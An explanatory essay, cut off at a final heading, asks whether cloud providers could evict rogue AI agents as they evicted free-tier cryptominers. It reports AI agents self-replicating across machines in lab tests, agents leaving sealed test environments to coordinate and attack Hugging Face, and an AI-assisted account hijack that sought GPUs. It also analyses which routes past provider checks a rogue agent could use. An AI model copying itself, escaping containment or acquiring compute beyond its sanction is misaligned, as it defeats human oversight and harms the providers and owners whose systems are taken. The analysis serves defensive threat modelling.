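# Rogue AI agents and cryptominers: why one is not evicted from the cloud like the other

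## What is the cryptominer precedent, and what would a rogue AI workload look like?

A cryptominer is a program that earns cryptocurrency by computing enormous numbers of hashes, which are short numerical fingerprints of data. Anyone may run one on their own computer, but here the word means a miner running on a provider's machine without the provider's permission. A provider is any company that rents out computing or gives it away. From late 2020 onwards, providers fought large numbers of these miners and removed many of them. They evicted miners, which means stopping the workload (the program a customer runs) and closing the account behind it, and they changed who could get free machines.

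A rogue AI agent would also need somebody else's machines. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for instance by running commands or sending messages. It is rogue when it acts outside the control of any responsible person or organisation. Could providers evict rogue agents as they evicted miners, or are the two kinds of software too different for that to work?

### How providers dealt with the miners

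Many providers offer a free tier of computing to attract users. Some of this computing comes as minutes on continuous-integration (CI) services, which automatically build and test software whenever a programmer changes it. CI services run code that their users submit, and when cryptocurrency prices rose, some users submitted miners.

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, was an early target. Anyone could copy a public project and propose a change, and GitHub's machines would run whatever tests came with the proposal, so attackers put mining programs into their proposals. One developer told The Record (*GitHub investigating crypto mining campaign abusing its server infrastructure*) that he had seen a single attack start up to 100 miners, and he traced the attacks back to at least November 2020. TechBeacon quoted Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, calling it "a cat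 and mouse game" and warning that without countermeasures, miners would use up all the available processor time. He said they were already taking up his engineers' time. GitHub (2021) put the effort at thousands of hours and dozens of countermeasures. In April 2021, GitHub began requiring someone with authority over a project to approve a newcomer's first proposal before any of its code ran.

Other services restricted free use or ended it. Docker (2021) ran a free service called Autobuilds, which packaged software for its users. In April 2021 its load doubled. Docker had closed about 10,000 accounts for mining by the end of the month, but roughly 2,200 new miners appeared the week after. It ended free Autobuilds on June 18. GitLab (2021), a rival of GitHub, began in May to ask new free users for a payment card, which it checked with a one-dollar authorisation that it never collected. The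 company conceded that it would "never fully solve platform abuse" but argued that each barrier would make abuse harder and more expensive. The card rule helped for a while. By the next financial quarter, however, staff had noticed mining on the free tier increasing again, according to GitLab's proposal *Help Trust and Safety mitigate crypto-abuse*.

Heroku, a hosting service owned by Salesforce, ended its free plans. In announcing the decision in August 2022, it cited the "extraordinary amount of effort" its staff put into dealing with fraud and abuse on those plans. Heroku did not mention mining, but there was plenty of it. Two months later the security company Sysdig exposed a campaign it named PURPLEURCHIN, whose operators automatically opened free accounts and mined on all of them. Morin (2022), in *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*, counted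 more than 30 accounts on GitHub, 2,000 on Heroku and 900 on a smaller service called Buddy. In January 2023 Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, published a much higher total in *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*. It put the number above 130,000, with 100,723 on Heroku alone, and traced the group's activity back to August 2019. It also found that the group kept going after Sysdig exposed it, and opened GitHub accounts fastest, at three to five a minute, the following month, November 2022.

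Mining on free accounts earned very little. Morin estimated that the operators would need several thousand accounts to earn $137, and that the same computing would cost a paying GitHub customer about $103,000. GitHub's own loss was presumably smaller, since $103,000 is the list price, but even at a large discount the operators would have lost money if they had paid for the computing. This largely explains why requiring cards and withdrawing free offers worked as well as they did. It also means that "expulsion" somewhat overstates what the providers achieved. Where they kept a free tier, they had to keep fighting abuse. Where they ended one, honest users lost it too. A Sysdig researcher interviewed for TechTarget's *Cryptomining campaign abused free GitHub account trials* thought this dilemma was hard to escape, because any sign-up easy enough to attract customers is also easy enough for abusers.

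### The argument from miners to AI agents

The hope that providers could do the same to rogue AI rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. An unwanted workload needs computing power.
2. Providers control the computing power.
3. Providers learned to recognise and remove one unwanted workload, the cryptominer.
4. Therefore they can recognise and remove another, the rogue AI agent.

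All software needs computing power, so that premise applies to AI agents as well as miners. But a miner computes on the machine it occupies, whereas some AI agents do most of their computing in another company's data centre. Providers control the machines they own, whatever software runs on them, but they don't control a neglected office server or a privately bought computer.

The historical premise depends on the particular nature of mining. Mining is repetitive work that keeps a processor busy for as long as it runs, and hardly anyone has an honest reason to do it on a software-testing service. A provider that finds it there can act without asking who the customer is or what the customer intends. Mining also earns so little per machine that a modest charge makes it unprofitable. The record of 2021 and 2022 is a weaker guide to workloads that lack any of these properties. For example, an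 agent doing work worth more than the rent of its machine would have no reason to leave when the free tier closed.

Yet miners also had properties that made them hard to remove. Unit 42 found that PURPLEURCHIN's operators had built their system from interchangeable parts, so one part could fail or disappear without harming the rest. When a provider closed an account, the operators could create another automatically. If an AI agent is slower to set up again, or needs rarer hardware, providers might find it easier to evict than a miner. The conclusion therefore can't be accepted or rejected as a whole, and miners and AI agents have to be compared one property at a time.

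### The parts of an AI workload

Every computer has a central processing unit (CPU), a chip that can do almost any kind of calculation, a few at a time. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does thousands of simple calculations at once and has its own fast memory. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, but GPUs also suit language models, because a model produces text mainly by multiplying very large tables of numbers.

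Those numbers are the model's weights. Developers set them during training, which is long and expensive, and then store them in files. The total size of the files is the number of weights times the bytes each one takes up. At two bytes each, a model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes, and one with 500 billion takes up a terabyte.

Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. To avoid repeating earlier calculations, the GPU keeps their intermediate results in the KV cache, named for the "keys" and "values" it stores. The cache takes up GPU memory in addition to the model's weights, and it grows as the text gets longer.

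A model by itself only turns text into more text. A harness makes it an agent. The harness is ordinary software that passes the model tasks, gives it tools such as a command line or a web browser, and carries out the actions specified in its output. The agent keeps instructions, notes and to-do lists between sessions in plain-text memory files, which often total no more than some tens of kilobytes, about the size of a long article.

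Where the inference happens divides rogue agents into two kinds, and most of the answers about eviction differ between them.

A self-hosting agent runs its own copy of the model. It needs the weights, software to run them, a harness, its instructions and sufficiently powerful hardware. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had agents copy everything but the hardware from one laboratory machine to another. A model with 27 billion weights ran on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 122 billion ran on two of the newer H100s, with 160 gigabytes between them. At two bytes per weight, the larger model would have taken up 244 gigabytes, so its weights must have been stored in a more compressed form.

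An API-dependent agent keeps only the harness and the memory files on its machine. For every step, the harness sends text through an application programming interface (API) to a model that someone else hosts, then acts on the text that comes back. Such an agent needs two providers, one for the small machine and one for the model, and either could cut it off. The machine's provider sees very little computing because the model's provider does it. The model's provider can also read what the agent sends, unless it has chosen not to look.

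An API-dependent agent can install a self-hosting one. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that Air and colleagues tested, ran on Anthropic's servers and had no access to its own weights, so it installed a copy of Qwen on the target machine. Qwen is a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

The table compares both kinds with the miner. "Fungibility" means how well one machine or one copy can stand in for another. "Legality of the work itself" means whether the work would be forbidden no matter who did it, which depends more on the provider's rules than on the law. Mining on CI machines is clearly forbidden, since GitLab's handbook lists it by name as a form of abuse.

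| Property | Cryptominer | Self-hosting agent | API-dependent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | For some coins any CPU will do; PURPLEURCHIN used free machines with two processor cores and 8 GB of memory | Usually one or more GPUs with enough memory for the weights and the KV cache | Any small machine with a network connection; the GPUs belong to the model's provider |
| Size | A small program | Gigabytes to terabytes of weights, plus inference software and harness | A harness and a little text |
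| State | Settings and an address for payment | Weights, memory files and, while it runs, the KV cache | Memory files and the credentials for the model |
| Interruption | Loses the calculation in hand | Loses the KV cache and must load the weights again elsewhere | Loses the step in hand and must start its harness again |
| Fungibility | Hashes from one machine are as good as hashes from another | Needs another machine with suitable GPUs and a copy of the weights | Nearly any machine will do, but the agent must keep or replace its access to a model |
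| Legality of the work itself | Forbidden on many free and CI services, whoever does it | Ordinary: many paying customers run inference | Ordinary: many paying customers run agents that call hosted models |

### The evidence so far

No one has publicly reported an established population of rogue AI agents, so there is no public example of a cloud provider evicting one. In October 2026, Sourbut sorted that year's incidents by type in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*. He found that AI agents had broken out of the environments meant to contain them and had broken into other people's systems, but wrote that full escape remained hypothetical.

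The nearest real event took place in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sealed test environment, to measure their hacking skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through a message board they had made, and that about 700 had gone on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack faded once many of the agents' runs had ended and the break-in had yielded little of what they were looking for. The episode provides little evidence about eviction, because the agents were running on computing that OpenAI had given them, so no provider had to pick them out from among its customers, and they stopped largely because their allotted runs were over.

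Some sceptics would not call these agents rogue. They pointed out to the Associated Press that the bots were pursuing goals that people had set them, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. That dispute matters for the theory of AI motives, but much less to a provider, who has to deal with a workload that no responsible person controls, however it started.

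More evidence comes from people who abuse AI computing. In *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, Poireault (2026) reported that in October 2026 the security company Symantec described a malicious agent built to carry out a whole cyberattack without human help, running on AI models it hijacks from their owners. The agent was meant to serve a cryptomining operation, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*. So the two workloads can appear together, with an agent breaking into systems and a miner earning the money. But this agent worked for human criminals, who could pay for things and restart it if it failed, while an agent with no human backing would have to do both itself.

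Laboratory tests give some evidence of whether an AI agent could copy itself onto cloud machines. *RepliBench*, published in April 2025 by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, split the task into four abilities: obtaining resources, obtaining the model's weights, installing them on new machines and staying there. The models of the time could already start up machines at cloud providers. They struggled with identity checks, the same kind of barrier that GitLab had used against miners, and with keeping an agent running reliably for long. Those models are now more than a year and a half old, so their failures are poor evidence of what their successors can do. Most of the comparison with miners has to rest on factors that depend far less on which model is the latest, such as how much memory a model needs and what a provider can see of the work on its machines.

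## Why does a miner lose almost nothing when it is shut down?

A network of computers, rather than a bank, keeps the accounts of cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin and Monero. It adds new payments in batches called blocks, and whoever produces the next valid block earns a reward in coins. To produce one, a miner takes a short summary of the block, adds an arbitrary number and computes the hash of the result. The block is valid if the hash falls below a target set by the network. Otherwise, the miner changes the number and tries again. Nobody can tell whether a number will work without trying it, and a failed attempt gives no information about the next one.

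### How a mining pool works

A single machine rarely finds a block. Rosenfeld's *Analysis of Bitcoin Pooled Mining Reward Systems* (2011) gives the example of a computer that tries a billion hashes a second. At the difficulty of the time, it would earn a reward about once every three months on average and would have a 1.18% chance of earning anything on a given day. Miners therefore join pools, which combine the work of many machines and divide the rewards. By 2019 almost nobody found Bitcoin blocks alone, according to *A Deep Dive into Bitcoin Mining Pools* (2019).

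Many pools communicate with their miners through a protocol named Stratum. Bitcoin Wiki's *Stratum mining protocol* lists its messages, and Zcash, another cryptocurrency, uses a variant with the same sequence:

1. The mining program connects to the pool and gives a name for itself. The pool gives the connection its own number, which goes into everything the machine hashes, so that no two machines repeat each other's work.
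2. The pool sends a job, which contains the data for building a block summary. It also sets a target much easier than the network's.
3. The program tries one number after another and throws away nearly all the results.
4. When a hash meets the pool's target, the program sends back the number that produced it. This near miss is known as a share.
5. The pool checks the share and credits the miner. Once in a while a share also meets the network's target, and the pool then has a block and a reward to divide.
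6. The pool sends a new job whenever the old one goes out of date.

Finding shares requires the work of looking for blocks, so a pool can pay for shares without knowing anything about the machine that found them. Rosenfeld's formula for the average payment per share in a fair pool is (1 − f)pB, where B is the reward for a block, p is the chance that a share is also a valid block, and f is the pool's fee. The payment does not depend on how long the machine has been running. Rosenfeld noted that mining on and off can make the income less regular but does not change the average per share. In one early payment scheme, miners who left a pool at the right moment earned more than those who stayed.

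### What the machine has to store

A miner needs a program, an address for payment and the current job. Anyone can download the program again. Under the first version of Stratum, the job can take up less than 200 bytes, according to Bitcoin Optech, a group that documents Bitcoin technology. Stratum jobs also carry a flag for making miners drop their current work immediately, so mining programs have to handle losing it even when no provider interferes.

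The coins go to the wallet identified by the payment address, not to the machine that earned them. *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana, 2019) estimated criminals' profits by extracting wallet addresses from samples of mining malware and adding up the payments that pools had publicly recorded to those wallets. It attributed more than 4.4% of all Monero to illicit mining. A provider that stops a miner cuts off its future earnings on that machine but can't recover coins that have already reached the wallet.

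The operator doesn't have to recover anything from the old machine either. It does no harm to skip the numbers that machine would have tried next, because any others are just as likely to succeed. A replacement needs only the program and the address, and the pool will send it a job.

### The mathematics of interruption

If a machine computes h hashes a second and each has a very small chance q of earning a share, shares arrive at an average rate of λ = hq per second. Because every hash is an independent attempt, the arrivals form a Poisson process, meaning that they occur randomly at a steady average rate and don't influence each other. The chance of waiting longer than t seconds for the next share is e^(−λt).

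Now suppose the machine has already run for a seconds without finding one. The chance that it must wait at least t seconds more is:

P(wait > a + t, given wait > a) = e^(−λ(a + t)) / e^(−λa) = e^(−λt)

The result does not depend on a, the time already spent, so earlier mining brings the next success no closer. Such a process is called memoryless. After three months without a block, the owner of the computer in Rosenfeld's example could still expect to wait another three. Stopping the machine therefore loses no progress, whereas someone who stops a long calculation halfway without saving it has to do the first half again.

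The real cost of an interruption is set-up time, the time from getting a new machine to doing useful work on it. Suppose a provider stops the miner every T seconds, and the operator immediately starts another that needs s seconds of set-up. In each period of T seconds the miner then works for T − s, so the useful share of its time is:

(T − s)/T = 1 − s/T

Suppose set-up takes 30 seconds and the provider stops the miner once an hour. The useful share is then 1 − 30/3600, or 99.2%. If the provider stopped it every ten minutes, the share would still be 95%. To halve the miner's output, the provider would have to stop each new copy within a minute of its start. The formula assumes that another machine is always available. If the operator has to search for one, the search time is added to s.

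### Which processors miners use

Only some coins have miners that are "CPU-bound", meaning that the speed of an ordinary processor limits how much they earn. The most important of these coins is Monero, which has used the RandomX algorithm since 30 November 2019, according to Monero's *Technical specs*. RandomX makes a miner run randomly generated programs on a simulated processor, and CPUs handle such varied work much better than single-purpose chips do.

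RandomX also needs a lot of memory. Its specification describes a 256 MiB cache (a MiB is about a million bytes), from which the program builds a dataset of about 2,080 MiB. Each hash in progress needs another 2 MiB of working space. A miner can run with the cache alone, but RandomX's documentation recommends that mode only for checking other people's results, because it is much slower. The full dataset fits easily into the 8 GB of memory on the free machines that PURPLEURCHIN used. Nobody has to save or copy the dataset, because the program can recalculate it from a key of at most 60 bytes.

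Recalculating the dataset accounts for part of the set-up time. *RandomX benchmark on 32 core Ampere eMAG ARM server* (hyc, 2019) reports that the dataset took about 2.5 seconds to fill with all 32 cores working. Two such cores would need roughly 20 to 40 seconds, depending on how much of the work they can split, so the 30 seconds in the example is about right for this step. Starting the machine and downloading the program would take additional time. Once mining began, a single core computed about 62 hashes a second, so a sudden stop would waste at most 16 milliseconds of its hashing.

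Set-up time did matter to people who mined in web browsers. Until 2019, some websites used their visitors' computers to mine Monero for as long as a page stayed open. *A first look at browser-based Cryptojacking* (2018) describes 11,000 otherwise empty websites that did this for about three months. Their 105,580 visits lasted 24 seconds on average and earned $7.69 in total. That is only about a cent per hour of mining, but mining still earned something despite being interrupted every 24 seconds or so. Under RandomX, a visit that short might end before mining had begun. *Robbery on DevOps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reported that browser mining declined once mining the main currencies required more than browsers could supply, and that CI services became an attractive replacement.

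RandomX has not kept specialised machines out altogether. WhatToMine's *Monero (XMR)*, a page of mining statistics, lists one from 2023, the Antminer X5, which computes 212,000 hashes a second and draws 1,350 watts. In *RandomX v2 testing*, SChernykh measured about 27,000 on a fast desktop processor in early 2026, and about 1,800 on an older laptop chip that draws 15 watts. That makes the X5 about 1.6 times as energy-efficient as the desktop chip at full power, and its real advantage is larger because this comparison leaves out the power used by the rest of the computer. The tests were for a new version of RandomX that does about 1.5 times as much work per hash. *Socio Technical Resilience in Monero*, a 2026 preprint, describes the new version as a defence against specialised machines such as the newer Antminer X9. But efficiency matters less to someone mining on a provider's machine, because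 the provider pays for the electricity.

Miners have also targeted GPUs, on which other coins are more profitable. Clark (2023), in *Google's Vertex AI Platform Gets Freejacked*, described an operator who opened trial accounts on Vertex AI, Google's service for building and running AI models, and used its GPUs to mine a coin called Dero. Clark estimated that the GPUs had about a sixfold advantage over a similar CPU. The operator created dozens of machines on each account, and each machine probably earned a dollar or two before the trial ran out. So a provider can't assume that miners will use only cheap CPUs and leave the GPUs to AI.

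### The point at which miners leave

If stopping a miner costs its operator so little, why did providers make any headway at all? An operator who wants money will go on opening accounts as long as each one earns more than it costs. Let r be the income from an hour of mining, H the number of hours an account lasts before the provider closes it or its allowance runs out, and c the cost of opening another. The operator continues as long as:

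r × H × (1 − s/T) > c

The factor in brackets is usually close to 1, so the loss depends mainly on rH, the income per account, which was tiny. At WhatToMine's rates for about October 2025, the Antminer X5 earned $6.25 a day. A free machine computing 1,000 hashes a second, which is plausible for two processor cores, would therefore earn about three cents a day. GitHub gave each free account 2,000 minutes a month, or 33 hours, which would be worth about four cents. Morin's estimates for PURPLEURCHIN in 2022 lead to a similar figure. She estimated that a free account cost GitHub $15 a month, so her total of $103,000 corresponds to nearly 6,900 accounts, each of which would have earned about two cents.

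Four cents is still a profit if the account costs nothing, and PURPLEURCHIN's software opened accounts automatically. If GitHub had found every miner within an hour instead of letting it use up its 33 hours, the income per account would have fallen to about a tenth of a cent, but the operators could have made up for it by opening more accounts. If each new account had cost them a dollar, they would have needed 34 days of uninterrupted mining, or about two years of free minutes, to earn it back, so even slow detection would have been enough to make the mining unprofitable.

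Providers therefore achieved more by raising c than by closing accounts one at a time. Even a card check that takes no money raises c, because an abuser needs a usable card for every new account. The increase is limited, though. Unit 42 found signs that PURPLEURCHIN had used stolen or fake cards on some services and left the bills unpaid, the largest about $190.

Charging a fee doesn't guarantee that miners will leave either. In The Record's *Crypto-mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms*, an engineer at CodeShip, a CI service, said that some miners paid its small account fees and then ran its machines at full capacity, because this was far cheaper than renting from Amazon. A fee drives miners away only if it exceeds their income, which rises and falls with the price of coins, so a fee that works one year may be too low the next. LayerCI, another CI company, noted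 in *Crypto miners are killing free CI* that the total value of cryptocurrencies rose from $190 billion in January 2020 to $2 trillion in April 2021. It estimated that a miner on one competitor's service earned $2.50 a month, and that running 60 at once would match a full-time wage in Vietnam, where the operator seemed to live.

Providers can also reduce r, the income from each hour. Li and colleagues found 1,974 cases of mining on CI services, which together brought in more than $20,000 a month. Reliable detection was difficult, so they designed a system that inserts short delays into CI jobs. The delays harm mining far more than ordinary work, because a miner must finish each task before the pool moves on to the next. In their tests, the delays made mining unprofitable, while 94.3% of ordinary CI jobs slowed by less than 10%.

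All of these measures work on accounts, and a miner on a hijacked computer doesn't need an account. *Malicious cryptocurrency miners* (2019) estimates that 10,000 hijacked computers brought in $854 a day or more, when criminals could rent that many for $67. At that margin, losing a few hundred machines because their owners noticed the miner would hardly matter.

The providers don't appear to have published before-and-after figures, so it is hard to say how much mining fell after each rule change. They had good reason to spend money on the problem, because the abuse cost them far more than it earned the miners. Clark estimated that a provider lost $53 for every dollar of a miner's profit.

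The calculation also assumes that the operator wants to make money. Morin thought profit was PURPLEURCHIN's most likely motive, but she also considered that the group might have wanted to distract from another attack, or to control most of the computing power behind a small currency so that it could approve false transactions. An operator with either of those aims might keep mining at a loss.

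## Does an AI agent's need for GPUs shut it out of cheap compute?

A miner can run on almost any machine its operator finds, because even the RandomX mining algorithm needs only about 2 GB of memory. A self-hosting agent needs a machine that can hold its whole model and run it at a useful speed, which rules out nearly everything that providers give away. The agent could still use machines that it pays for or breaks into, though how many of them would be suitable depends mainly on the size of the model.

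### How much memory a model needs

Engineers also call a model's weights its parameters, and the memory they take up is easy to work out:

weight memory = parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers often publish a model's weights at 16 bits each. Anyone can shrink the file by rounding them to 8 or 4 bits, which is called quantisation. At 8 bits, or one byte, a model with 27 billion parameters needs 27 GB and one with a trillion needs 1 TB. Rounding to 8 bits usually does little harm to a model's output, and although 4 bits does more, people who run models at home often accept the loss.

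| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 1 TB | 500 GB |

A trillion parameters is a realistic size for a strong open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, has about that many. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights alone would fill more than twelve H100 GPUs, which have 80 GB of memory each.

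The KV cache needs room too. A model processes text in a series of stages called layers. For every token, each layer stores "keys" and "values" in several parallel units, the KV heads, and the head dimension is the number of figures in each key or value. The size of the cache is therefore:

KV cache = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per figure

For a model with 64 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128 that stores each number in two bytes, every token adds 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes to the KV cache, where the first 2 counts the key and the value. At that rate, 100,000 tokens take up about 26 GB. Many newer models store less per token, but agents build up long texts faster than chatbots do because the harness keeps adding command output and file contents.

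If the model with 27 billion parameters had this shape, at 8 bits and with a text of that length it would need 27 GB for the weights and 26 GB for the cache, or 53 GB in total. That fits on one data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. A second agent could share the weights but would need its own cache, which would bring the total to 79 GB.

### Why ordinary processors are slow at inference

Some servers have more than a terabyte of ordinary memory, so why would an agent need GPUs at all? The trouble is speed. To write one token, a processor has to fetch from memory every weight the model uses, together with the KV cache, and it does only a little arithmetic with each figure. Fetching usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The limit is then the memory bandwidth, which is the amount of data the memory can deliver each second:

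tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / (weights read + KV cache)

An ordinary desktop computer can read roughly 50 GB a second from memory, and an 80 GB A100 about 2,000 GB. With a short text, a model with 27 GB of weights could generate at most two tokens a second on the desktop and about 74 on the A100. With 100,000 tokens in the cache, both would slow to about half that speed. A 1,000-token reply would then take nearly 18 minutes on the desktop and 27 seconds on the A100.

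Reading input is even slower on a CPU. A processor can handle many input tokens each time it fetches the weights, so the limit becomes how fast it can do arithmetic, and GPUs are much faster at that. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so reading 100,000 tokens with the 27-billion-parameter model takes about 5.4 quadrillion operations. Four processor cores performing 200 billion operations a second in total would need seven and a half hours. An A100 running at half its rated speed would need about 35 seconds.

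Two developments make GPUs less necessary. Large servers read from many memory modules at once, and some recent server processors reach 600 GB a second or more. Many of the biggest models also use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters per token, or 16 GB at 4 bits each. At 600 GB a second, a server with well over 500 GB of memory could in principle write nearly 40 tokens a second with this model, although it would still read long inputs slowly. A provider that watched only its GPU machines could therefore miss a slow agent on a large CPU server. But these servers are also expensive, and no free tier includes them.

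### What providers give away

GitHub still gives public projects free, unlimited use of machines with four processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 14 GB of disk space, according to its *Supported runners and hardware resources*. Private projects get machines with two cores and 8 GB of memory, and a monthly allowance of minutes. None of the standard machines comes with a data-centre GPU.

These machines would suit a Monero miner well, but the 27-billion-parameter model at 8 bits is too large for both their memory and their disk. At 4 bits it would leave half a gigabyte of disk free and generate perhaps three tokens a second. A model with 8 billion parameters would fit easily at 4 bits and might generate ten tokens a second, but models that small are much weaker at the long, many-step tasks an agent has to do.

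Google Cloud gives new customers $300 of credit for 90 days. To verify their identity, they must provide a payment method, and some must also verify a bank account. During the trial they can't add GPUs to their machines or ask for higher limits. Google also explicitly forbids mining on the trial. That rule is needed because a miner would run on the trial's machines, while the ban on GPUs keeps most large models out without any rule about AI. The permanent free tier includes only one very small machine, an e2-micro, with 30 GB of disk, and Google always charges for GPUs.

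GitHub does rent out GPUs, but only to organisations on its paid Team and Enterprise Cloud plans, which also need a valid credit card on file and a spending limit above zero. The only Nvidia machine listed in GitHub's *Machine sizes for larger runners* has a single Tesla T4 with 16 GB of memory. At 4 bits, the 27-billion-parameter model would fit on the T4 with 2.5 GB to spare. If its cache had the shape described above, that 2.5 GB would hold fewer than 10,000 tokens, and fewer still once the inference software used some of the memory.

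Free notebook services are the main exception. They let students and researchers run code in a web browser, and Google's Colab has for years given some free users access to a GPU such as the T4. Colab doesn't guarantee a GPU, and it limits the length of each session. A small model can run there for a while, but an agent that depended on it would have to move each time a session ended.

Providers can keep self-hosting agents off free machines more easily than miners. GitHub had to develop dozens of countermeasures against miners, but free machines have too little memory to run most self-hosting agents.

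### Quotas, prices and identity checks

Paying customers can't always get GPUs either. Large clouds set quotas, which limit how much of each resource a customer may use. A Google Cloud customer who wants GPUs must request a quota for each GPU model in each region, and another for the total number of GPUs across all regions. Even with these quotas, the customer can't get a GPU in a region that has none free. For the H200, the B200 and newer chips, Google lists no standard quota, only quotas for customers who sign a longer commitment or accept machines that Google can take back at any time.

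These limits also affect honest customers. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a customer with active billing described asking for one small GPU to train a Korean text-to-speech model. The expected bill was $35 to $140 a month. The customer's quota was zero, the online form accepted only a number "between 0 and 0", and an automatic system turned down a second request. The complaint shows that a payment card is not always enough to get a GPU, though a single case can't show how often this happens.

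Quotas make eviction harder to recover from for a GPU tenant than for a miner, because the tenant needs a new quota as well as a new account. Google says that a customer's quotas may rise with use over time, so a replacement account is likely to start with a smaller quota than the old one had. Closing accounts one at a time achieved little against PURPLEURCHIN, but it should achieve more where each new account has to build up a history before it is useful.

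Smaller GPU rental firms compete partly by making this easier, and how strong the barrier is depends on the market. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, put the price of an H100 at about $2.85 an hour at the start of 2024. By August, customers who needed one for only days or weeks could find it for $1 to $2 an hour. In 2025 SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, described a buyers' market, with about 100 GPU clouds competing for mostly the same customers. Then demand for AI services jumped. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in 2026 that H100 rental prices had risen by 40% and that customers had rushed to secure GPUs at both large and small clouds. A rental firm has more reason to take anyone who pays during a glut than during a shortage, when it can choose its customers and an evicted tenant may find nothing else.

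Rental marketplaces now charge around $2.40 an hour, or about $58 a day, for an H100 that won't be reclaimed mid-rental. The free two-core machine in the earlier mining example would earn about three cents a day, so an agent would have to earn nearly 2,000 times as much to cover its rent. But $2.40 an hour is far below the minimum wage in any rich country. An agent that could reliably do even poorly paid office work could pay the rent, and several agents sharing one copy of the weights could split it. The price that drove miners off paid machines would therefore keep out only agents that can't find paid work or steal the money.

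Payment also changes the provider's incentives. Providers hunted down miners who didn't pay because those miners cost them money. A rogue agent that paid its bills would bring in income, and to catch it, a rental firm would have to investigate a customer that had caused no problems.

### An intruder who went looking for GPUs

An agent could also use someone else's account. A break-in that the security company Sysdig observed on November 28, 2025 gives some idea of how this might work. The intruder was apparently human but had a good deal of help from AI. Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, inferred the help from the attack's speed and the style of its code, and noted that comments in the code were in Serbian.

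The intruder found working credentials for a company's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account in publicly readable storage and gained administrator privileges eight minutes later. After using the account to run AI models that AWS hosts, the intruder searched for ready-made deep learning software images. The intruder then tried five times to start a p5.48xlarge, a machine with eight H100 GPUs, but each attempt failed with the error "Insufficient capacity".

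That message means AWS had no such machine free at that moment. No alarm had gone off, and AWS had not refused the customer. The intruder then successfully started an older type, the p4d.24xlarge, which had eight A100s with 40 GB each, for a total of 320 GB of GPU memory. Brucato and Clark gave its price as $32.77 an hour, or roughly $23,600 a month.

The machine ran for five minutes, at a cost of less than three dollars, before the intruder shut it down for unknown reasons. Its purpose is also uncertain. A script left in the company's storage would have set up such a machine for training a model, but it tried to fetch code from an address that didn't exist. Brucato and Clark thought the intruder might have wanted to train a model or resell the computing power.

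The GPU shortage therefore held the intruder up only until they requested an older type of machine. The checks on new customers were no obstacle, because a hijacked account comes with its owner's payment card, identity and quota. For a self-hosting agent, whether the older machine was good enough would have depended on the size of its model. The machine's 320 GB of GPU memory could hold the 27-billion-parameter model several times over, but not a trillion-parameter model, which needs about 500 GB even at 4 bits per parameter. The p5, with 640 GB, could have held the larger model at 4 bits.

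An intruder who hijacks a cloud account risks being noticed when the owner gets the bill. The owner of a neglected office computer may never notice a miner on it, but a company that doesn't normally rent GPUs is much more likely to notice an extra $786 a day. AWS also lets an organisation block types of machine it has not approved, even for its own administrators' accounts, and Brucato and Clark recommended doing so. Blocking large GPU machines wouldn't disrupt a company that never uses them, whereas blocking ordinary CPU machines, which miners can use, would stop the company's own work.

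### Models that fit on one GPU

A rogue agent has an easier time if its model is small. It can't host the strongest closed models unless someone steals their weights. The best open-weight models trail those by some months, and models that fit on one GPU trail by more. But a small model may still be capable enough to keep itself running and spread. In the laboratory experiment by Air and colleagues, one of the models that carried out the copying had 27 billion parameters and needed a single A100.

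At 4 bits per parameter, a model of the same size fits on a gaming card. An Nvidia RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, which leaves about 10 GB after the weights, enough for some 40,000 tokens in the example above. The card can read about 1,000 GB a second from memory, so it could write up to 74 tokens a second when the text is short, as fast as the A100 running the 8-bit version. Recent Apple computers can run such models too, because their processors and graphics chips share one pool of fairly fast memory.

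A cloud provider cannot evict an agent from a home gaming computer. The computer's owner or an internet provider could, but neither has a cloud company's staff or its view of thousands of machines at once. Researchers have built an experimental worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next, whose agents run on small open-weight models. Where a newly infected machine was powerful enough, the worm installed another copy of the model. Elsewhere, its agents sent their queries back to the machine the worm had spread from. This way, only some of the infected machines need a GPU.

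Small models also get better over time, as developers fit more ability into the same number of parameters, so an agent can do more with the same 24 GB of memory. GPU scarcity therefore protects providers most against agents that need the largest models, and this protection weakens as smaller models improve. However, defenders can use the largest models to find and fix the weaknesses that an agent would exploit if it settled for a smaller model to run on cheap hardware.

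### Whether GPU rental could be closed to rogue agents

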